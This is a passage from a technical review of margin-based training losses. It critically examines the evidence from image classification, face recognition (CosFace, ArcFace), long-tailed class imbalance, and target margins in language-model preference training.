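Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, they found gains with the full training set, and all of these gains exceed the reported spreads. They do not say how many runs the spreads summarise. On MNIST, the new loss reached 99.16% accuracy against 99.09% for cross-entropy, a difference of seven images in 10,000. Elsayed and colleagues' cross-entropy network had reached 99.4%.

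The baselines were weak. Lyu and colleagues tuned the settings specific to the new margin-distribution loss but kept the learning rate and momentum at common defaults for every loss, so cross-entropy was not tuned. They also removed weight decay from all the networks. With 5% of the data and dropout, the margin-distribution loss beat cross-entropy by 8.0 points, but adding batch normalisation to cross-entropy improved it by 11.2 points.

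The results do support the theory in one respect. Across the four losses they compared, the networks with more even margins were more accurate:

| Loss | Mean margin divided by standard deviation, training data | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2.35 | 71.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 2.38 | 72.2% |
| Soft hinge | 2.63 | 74.0% |
| Margin-distribution | 3.20 | 76.8% |

The bound's factor (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) is about 22% smaller for the margin-distribution loss than for cross-entropy. But four losses are too few to establish a relationship, and the loss with the most even margins differs from the others in more than one way.

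The Halfway loss of Szymanski and colleagues also makes the margins more even. It divides each margin by the largest absolute margin in the batch, so scaling up the scores does not reduce the loss, and then penalises the squared difference between the result and 1/2. With more than two classes, each class's score has its own loss, which gives less weight to images of other classes because there are more of them.

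Szymanski and colleagues repeated every comparison ten times, using the same initial weights for both losses in each trial. The table gives the test error in per cent and its standard deviation across trials.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Halfway loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small, fully connected | 2.26 ± 0.09 | 2.32 ± 0.11 |
| | Large, fully connected | 1.96 ± 0.11 | 1.62 ± 0.12 |
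| | Convolutional | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.04 |
| smallNORB (toys) | Small, fully connected | 32.0 ± 2.8 | 31.8 ± 5.6 |
| | Large, fully connected | 27.8 ± 3.6 | 22.6 ± 1.5 |
| | Convolutional | 12.5 ± 1.1 | 11.0 ± 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small, fully connected | 50.1 ± 0.5 | 51.7 ± 0.7 |
| | Large, fully connected | 51.3 ± 0.5 | 46.6 ± 0.4 |
| | Convolutional | 30.1 ± 0.9 | 27.8 ± 0.5 |

The Halfway loss did better with all six larger networks. With the small networks, it was clearly worse on CIFAR-10, and the differences on MNIST and smallNORB were within the spread between runs. The gains for the convolutional networks on MNIST and smallNORB were only slightly larger than the spread between runs, although the ten repeats make them more credible.

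These baselines were weak too. With cross-entropy, the large fully connected network did worse on CIFAR-10 than the small one, which suggests overfitting. Szymanski and colleagues deliberately used almost no regularisation (measures such as weight decay that limit overfitting) and trained every network with the same learning rate.

Both losses penalise margins that are too far above their target, so neither simply rewards large margins. Szymanski and colleagues even suggest that the mean margin is irrelevant in deep networks. Their results are therefore evidence about how even the margins are, and do little to show whether larger ones help.

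### Training for the all-layer margin

Wei and Ma tested their theory with a training method that tries to enlarge the all-layer margin, the smallest combined disturbance of the layers that causes an error. Their method, AMO, processes each batch in three steps:

1. Compute how the cross-entropy changes when the outputs of the hidden layers change.
2. Disturb those outputs slightly in the direction that raises the cross-entropy, in proportion to their size.
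3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy of the disturbed network.

The general method repeats the second step several times, with a term that keeps the disturbances small. Wei and Ma used a single step starting from zero disturbance, where that term has no effect. The resulting loss is approximately cross-entropy plus a penalty on how sensitive the cross-entropy is to changes in the hidden layers. Using more steps did not change their results much.

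The networks were WideResNets, which are residual networks with many channels per layer. The table gives the lowest validation error, in per cent, that a 28-layer network reached during a single training run.

| Dataset | Setting | Standard training | Standard training with tuned dropout | AMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Usual data augmentation | 3.82 | 3.52 | 3.00 |
| | No augmentation | 8.28 | | 6.47 |
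| | 20% random labels | 8.17 | | 6.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Usual data augmentation | 18.85 | 18.77 | 17.78 |
| | No augmentation | 30.04 | | 24.67 |

AMO also improved a 16-layer WideResNet and VGG-19, an older convolutional network. The standard networks in these experiments were much stronger than those of Lyu and colleagues or Szymanski and colleagues, and the gain remained with the full CIFAR training sets and augmentation. AMO is therefore the best evidence among these methods that a margin-inspired loss can help on ordinary data.

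Wei and Ma tuned dropout in the baseline but left its other settings at the defaults of a public implementation. They ran each setting once and reported the lowest error in the run, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low for both methods. The gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 points when the baseline uses tuned dropout. The smaller gain is about twice the spread that Lyu and colleagues found in their regularised AlexNet runs, but WideResNets may vary by a different amount. The disturbance also needs an extra pass through the network, which roughly doubles the computation per update, so a baseline given the same total computation could train for longer.

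Even if AMO's gain is real, margins need not be the cause. Wei and Ma note that the all-layer margin can be viewed as a form of sharpness, because it measures how stable the predictions are under perturbations of the network. In the large comparisons of networks, sharpness measures predicted the generalisation gap better than output margins did, so AMO may help by reducing sharpness.

AMO also helped with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images. Under a 50-step attack on CIFAR-10, it lowered the 28-layer network's error from 45.5% to 42.4%. Wei and Ma tuned AMO's settings for this test, including the 28-layer network's weight decay.

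### From predictor to training penalty

*Input margins can predict generalization too* measures input margins only in directions in which real images vary. These constrained margins generally predicted generalisation better than other margins. If larger constrained margins caused better generalisation, a loss that enlarged them should raise test accuracy.

In *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks*, a master's dissertation at North-West University in South Africa, Brooks (2025) built the constrained margin into two existing methods for enlarging input margins, the loss of Elsayed and colleagues and a newer method called DyART. On CIFAR-10, maximising constrained margins improved neither generalisation nor adversarial robustness.

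*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduced DyART. For a correctly classified example at distance d from the decision boundary, its loss is e^(−αd)/α if d is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope has magnitude e^(−αd), so the examples closest to the boundary have the most influence, much as in AdaBoost. DyART ignores misclassified examples, so it starts with ordinary cross-entropy training. It finds the distances by repeating the first-order estimate, and it calculates how each distance changes with the weights instead of treating part of the formula as constant.

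In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) investigate which of these differences matter. They start from the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, applied only at the input of a VGG-16 network, and add DyART's components one at a time. To compare the losses alone, they leave out the ten million synthetic images and the weight averaging used in the original DyART. They test the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which does not use the network's gradients.

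According to the dissertation, calculating how the distance changes with the weights made the networks substantially more robust. The shortcut of Elsayed and colleagues therefore reduced robustness, an effect not visible in their MNIST accuracy. More precise estimates of the distance did not improve generalisation.

Larger input margins can come with lower test accuracy. DyART was more robust than two other adversarial-training methods but less accurate on unaltered images. Brooks and colleagues note that adversarial training itself often lowers accuracy on such images.

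Brooks's experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a good predictor of generalisation also works as a training objective. It used one dataset and two ways of building the penalty, so a better-designed penalty might still help. But the result is what we would expect if some other property of the networks produced both the large constrained margins and the high accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues had warned of this with their example of the support-vector machine's weight vector.

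### How much depends on the baseline

One loss can look better than another because it suits the chosen learning rate. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) compared cross-entropy with the squared loss under two ways of scaling a network's weights and learning rates with its width. Under the standard scaling, cross-entropy allowed much larger learning rates and gave clearly better results. Under the alternative, which keeps training stable as networks get wider, that advantage largely disappeared. Both Lyu and colleagues and Szymanski and colleagues used one learning rate for all their losses, so the choice of learning rate could explain their gains.

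Cross-entropy is also hard to beat in repeated runs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared it with five other losses on small, balanced training sets, using five random seeds for each. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, cross-entropy reached 84.1% ± 0.5 on a residual network and 83.0% ± 0.3 on a VGG network. It beat four established alternatives on both networks, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Only the paper's new loss did better, by 1.2 points on the residual network and 0.5 on VGG.

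The new loss adds an interaction between the examples in a batch and does not enforce a margin. Its advantage grew as data became scarcer relative to the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images and a VGG network, it beat cross-entropy by 9.5 points, more than the 2.5-point gain of Elsayed and colleagues with scarce CIFAR-10 data. A large gain over cross-entropy with few images is therefore not enough to show that margins are responsible.

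## Margin losses in face recognition, unbalanced data and preference training

Margin losses brought little improvement on ordinary image benchmarks with plentiful, correctly labelled data, but they are common in face recognition. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes one of them, ArcFace, as widely applied and state of the art. Researchers have also used margins for data in which some classes are rare and for training language models on pairs of answers.

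Face recognition, classification with unbalanced data and preference training all differ from ordinary classification. A face recognition system must handle people who are not in its training data, so it cannot just output one of the training names. It turns each photograph into a feature vector and decides that two photographs show the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough. Margin bounds limit the error on new examples of the training classes, so they do not cover new people. With unbalanced data, the classes stay the same, but a class with 50 training images may count as much in the test as one with 5,000. Preference training has no classes, and the language model learns only that one answer to a prompt is better than another.

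### Angular margins

The last layer of a classification network has one weight vector for each class. A class's score is the length of its weight vector times the length of the feature vector times cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two. Training can therefore lower the cross-entropy by lengthening the vectors, which does not help a system that compares angles.

*Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2016) replaced cos φ with cos(mφ) in the correct class's score, where m is a whole number. If two classes have weight vectors of equal length that are 90° apart, the ordinary boundary lies 45° from each. With m = 4, a feature between the two vectors must be within 18° of its own class's vector for the altered score to win, which leaves a gap of 54° between the classes. This loss was hard to train on data with thousands of people, so Liu and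 colleagues started close to cross-entropy and introduced the margin gradually.

Two later losses are easier to train. They fix every weight vector at length 1 and every feature vector at length s, so the network cannot satisfy them by scaling up its features, as it can with the hinge loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract the margin from the cosine, and Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, add it to the angle. The correct class's score becomes

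CosFace: s(cos φ − m)

ArcFace: s cos(φ + m)

The scores of the wrong classes are still s times the cosine of their angles, and all the scores go into the usual cross-entropy loss. Both papers use s = 64. The typical margin is 0.35 for CosFace and 0.5 radians (about 29°) for ArcFace.

Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph's feature vector is 50° from the right person's weight vector and 70° from the other's. The wrong person's score is 64 × cos 70°, or 21.9.

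| Training loss | Score of the right person | Loss on this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 41.1 | 0.000000004 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 18.7 | 3.2 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.3 |

The prediction is correct in every row. Without a margin the loss is almost zero, so the photograph has almost no effect on training. With ArcFace, if the other angle stayed at 70°, the feature would have to move to within about 41° of the right person's vector for the two people's scores to tie.

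Without a margin, the large scale s brings the loss close to zero once the correct cosine is slightly ahead. With two classes and s = 64, the loss is only 0.002 when the correct cosine is 0.1 ahead. Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on s. With 10,575 people in the training data, s must be at least 13.9 for a feature that points exactly along its class's vector to get a probability of 99%.

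### Results on faces

The standard test is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 6,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing either the same person or two different people. Liu and colleagues trained on 490,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people and raised accuracy on LFW from 96.5% with cross-entropy to 98.7% with m = 4. Their loss also lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 from 9.05% to 7.58%.

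Wang and colleagues varied only the margin m, from 0 to 0.45. Accuracy on LFW and on a set of video clips was lowest at m = 0 and levelled off at m = 0.35. Above 0.45, training failed to converge. On MegaFace, which requires finding the right person among a million other faces, CosFace identified 77.1%, compared with 54.9% for cross-entropy, a figure Wang and colleagues credit to an earlier paper.

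Deng and colleagues ran their own, stronger cross-entropy baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent on LFW and on two harder tests, whose pairs differ a lot in pose or in age. SphereFace succeeded Liu and colleagues' loss and also multiplies the angle.

| Training loss | LFW | Pose | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
| Cross-entropy with fixed lengths, no margin | 98.56 | 89.79 | 88.72 |
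| SphereFace | 99.11 | 94.38 | 91.70 |
| CosFace | 99.51 | 95.44 | 94.56 |
| ArcFace | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

ArcFace beat its closest control, the loss with fixed lengths and no margin, by up to 6.4 points, but it beat plain cross-entropy by at most 2.8. Fixing the lengths lowers accuracy, so much of the margin's benefit offsets that drop. On LFW, ArcFace made about 28 mistakes and plain cross-entropy about 55. Deng and colleagues compared settings on these same three tests, which probably makes their chosen margin look better than it is, but all ArcFace margins from 0.4 to 0.55 gave results within 0.3 points of each other.

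They also measured angles, and found that for new people the margin brought the features of each person's photographs closer together but hardly moved different people apart. Compared with the loss without a margin, ArcFace reduced the average angle between a photograph's features and the centre of that person's features from 50.5° to 38.5° on the training data, and from 34.0° to 28.1° on the new people in LFW. The average angle between a person's centre and the nearest other person's grew from 59.2° to 65.8° on the training data, but only from 65.6° to 66.6° on LFW.

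Errors in the test labels can affect measured accuracy far more than the choice between margin losses. Deng and colleagues found many wrong labels in MegaFace and corrected them by hand. The corrections raised ArcFace's identification rate from 81.0% to 98.4% and CosFace's from 80.6% to 97.9%. The two losses differed by about half a percentage point both before and after.

### A re-test under equal conditions

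Face recognition is a form of metric learning, which trains networks to place similar inputs close together. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined why papers in this field kept reporting large gains, often more than double the accuracy of older methods. Newer methods had often used better networks, larger feature vectors or stronger data augmentation than their baselines. Most papers had no validation set and chose their settings using the test results. Some baselines were also poorly tuned. The triplet loss requires an image to be closer, by a set margin, to a member of its own class than to a member of another. One widely copied result for this loss used a margin of 1, when the best value is about 0.1.

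Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods, all starting from the same pretrained network. For each method, they used cross-validation to choose the best of 50 settings, then trained ten times with that setting. The test classes did not appear in training, as in face recognition. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class when images are compared using the joined features of four networks.

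| Training loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.13 | 81.78 | 73.12 |
| Cross-entropy with fixed lengths, no margin | 2017 | 65.65 | 83.16 | 75.67 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.32 | 85.52 | 75.79 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50 | 85.44 | 76.20 |

The contrastive loss, published thirteen years before ArcFace appeared at a conference, pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart until they are a threshold distance from each other. It did best of these four on bird images. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that the newest methods were at most marginally better than the old ones. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had already re-run 12 algorithms under equal conditions and also found that some new ones did significantly worse than expected.

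The last three rows show the effect of the angular margin itself. It added about 2 points on birds and cars, well beyond the spread between runs, but at most 0.5 on products. With the features of single networks, both margin losses scored 0.8 to 0.9 points lower on products than the loss without a margin. The re-test used no face data, so it does not overturn the face results. It does show that the same losses bring smaller and less consistent gains on other data, although nothing in their formulas is specific to faces.

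### Larger margins for rare classes

*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a dataset with 6,472 photographs of the most common snake species and 5 of the rarest. Ordinary training on such data tends to neglect the rare classes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* by removing 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews. A network trained with cross-entropy then misclassified 2.9% of the positive test reviews and 70.8% of the negative ones.

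Cao and colleagues apply a margin bound to each class separately. If a class has k training examples and a smallest output margin of θ, its error is at most about √(C/k)/θ, where C measures the complexity of the networks. For a test in which two classes count equally, the quantity to minimise is therefore

1/(θ₁√k₁) + 1/(θ₂√k₂)

Moving the boundary towards one class gives the other exactly as much margin as the first loses, so θ₁ + θ₂ stays fixed. At the best position, a tiny shift leaves the total unchanged, so the two terms must change at equal and opposite rates:

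1/(θ₁²√k₁) = 1/(θ₂²√k₂)

This gives θ₁/θ₂ = (k₂/k₁)^(1/4), so the margin of a class with k examples should be proportional to k^(−1/4). With 5,000 and 50 examples and margins that sum to 1, the best margins are 0.24 and 0.76. The quantity above is then 0.245, compared with 0.311 when the margins are equal. For the snakes, the rarest species should have six times the margin of the most common one.

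The exponent depends on which bound we start from. For a bound proportional to 1/(θ²k), like the sharper bounds for votes without small margins, the same calculation gives k^(−1/3), as Cao and colleagues point out. They derive the rule only for two classes, then extend it to any number.

Their loss is CosFace with a different margin for each class, scaled so that the rarest class gets a margin of 0.5 or 0.3. They combined it with deferred re-weighting, which trains normally until the learning rate drops, then weights each example by the inverse of its class's size. The table gives the error in per cent on balanced test sets. The CIFAR training sets had 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Class sizes fell gradually in two of them, while the "two sizes" version had five large and five small classes. iNaturalist is a naturally unbalanced set of photographs of 8,142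 species.

| Method | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, two sizes | CIFAR-100, gradual | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.6 | 36.7 | 61.7 | 42.9 |
| Cross-entropy, deferred re-weighting | 25.1 | 28.4 | 59.3 | 36.3 |
| Same margin for all classes, deferred re-weighting | 24.9 | 27.7 | 59.5 | |
| Class-dependent margins, deferred re-weighting | 23.0 | 23.1 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

Re-weighting accounts for more than half of each improvement. Adding a uniform margin to re-weighting helped very little, even though Cao and colleagues tuned the margin's size, while class-dependent margins lowered the error by a further 1.4 to 5.3 points. This suggests that the gain comes more from shifting the boundary towards the common classes than from enlarging margins in general. On the film reviews, the full method lowered the error on negative reviews from 70.8% to 30.8% but raised the error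 on positive reviews from 2.9% to 4.9%.

### Why example weights fade, and two alternatives

Giving rare examples more weight from the start would be simpler, but the effect of this weighting can fade during training. Suppose there are two training points, one from each class, at a distance of 1, and we can only move the boundary between them. One point has 100 times the weight of the other. With the exponential loss, multiplying a term by 100 is equivalent to lowering that point's score by ln 100, or 4.6. When the model's weight vector has length 10, the best boundary leaves a margin of 0.73 for the heavier point and 0.27 for the other. At length 100 the margins are 0.52 and 0.48, and they approach 0.5 as the length keeps growing. Cross-entropy behaves similarly, because training moves towards the maximum margin, which does not depend on the example weights. Deferred re-weighting can still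 help in practice because training stops long before this limit and usually includes weight decay.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), by Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem by using losses that fall as a power of the score instead of exponentially. With a loss of 1/s³, where s is the score, the same two points have margins of 0.76 and 0.24 however large the model's weights become. The paper shows that example weights keep their influence under such losses, even in networks large enough to fit all the training data.

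The other alternative, logit adjustment, corrects the scores directly. Menon and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the probability a network learns for a class is proportional to the class's share of the training data, π, times the probability of the input given the class. In a balanced test the shares are equal, so we should divide by π, which means subtracting ln π from the class's score. For the snakes, the rarest species then ranks above the most common one whenever its original score is less than 7.2 lower.

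Adding ln π to the scores during training instead has a similar effect. It amounts to requiring the rarest species to lead the most common one by an extra 7.2, while letting the most common one trail by 7.2. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) therefore counts the method as both calibration and margin learning. However, the argument for it is that the adjustment is consistent with minimising the balanced error, as *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) explains, and does not involve margin bounds.

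The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this may not hold for rare classes, because a handful of images may represent a class poorly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training shares in the correction with each class's share of the trained model's average predictions. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

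In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), logit adjustment reached 47.2% accuracy on unbalanced CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% for drawing training images equally from all classes. On the rare classes, logit adjustment reached 26.1% and equal sampling reached 18.2%. Using both raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31.4% but lowered overall accuracy to 45.0%, because accuracy on the common classes fell.

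### Class separation and other tasks

Margin losses pull the features of each class together, which may remove information that other tasks need. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses and penalties. They tuned each one and repeated it eight times. They did not test explicit margins, but one of the losses, cosine softmax, is CosFace without the margin m and with a constant added to each class's score.

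They measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance between images of the same class to the average between all images. This measure is 0 if the classes are no tighter than the data as a whole and 1 if all images of a class have features in the same direction. To test the features on another task, they trained a linear classifier on them without changing the network. The table shows four of the nine.

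| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Accuracy on foods (%) | Accuracy on cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Separate yes-or-no loss for each class | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Every alternative separated the classes more than cross-entropy, and all except squared error raised ImageNet accuracy significantly, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Losses that separated the classes more tended to give lower average accuracy on the other tasks (rank correlation −0.93). The differences between losses were confined to roughly the last third of the network. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network further on each new task, the best alternative beat cross-entropy by only 0.2 points on average, which was not significant.

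Changing the scale within a single loss gives the same pattern. Lowering the scale of cosine softmax from 100 to 20 raised class separation from 0.24 to 0.63 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but reduced accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Lowering it further to 12.5 raised separation to 0.77 and reduced accuracy on cars to 25.7%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, stayed at 77.6%.

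The face results seem to conflict with this, since tighter classes helped with new people. A likely reason is that new faces differ from one another in much the same ways as the training faces, whereas telling car models apart requires details that ImageNet's classes do not depend on. Kornblith and colleagues found one exception that fits this explanation, in which slightly greater separation helped on a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which also occur in ImageNet. They also cite conflicting results on learning new classes from a few examples. One study improved accuracy by increasing separation, but another improved it by reducing separation, using cosine softmax with a negative margin.

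### Target margins in preference training

In preference training, a language model learns from prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. SimPO, a method that Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024, gives each answer a score r, which is a constant β times the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. With a target margin m, the loss is

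ln(1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected − m))

Suppose β = 2.5 and the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.4 for the rejected one, so their scores differ by 1. The loss is 0.31 without a target margin and 2.13 with m = 3. As with CosFace, the model keeps learning from a pair it already ranks correctly.

Unlike a classification margin, this margin compares the probabilities of two given texts. The training aims to improve the new texts that the model writes, but the margin bounds do not cover the quality of those texts. The gap can even widen while the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if the two log-probabilities fall to −1.2 and −2.0, the gap in the scores doubles to 2.

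Meng, Xia and Chen found that larger target margins made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly. However, the share of its own answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer rose and then fell. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Jie Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the margin separately for each pair. The method gives more influence to clear preferences and less to ambiguous pairs, which are more likely to have the wrong label. Sun and colleagues reported an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. This supports adapting the margin to the data, but not increasing it for every pair. Larger targets also reduced accuracy more in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's 2026 experiment, although their target applied to next tokens instead of whole answers.
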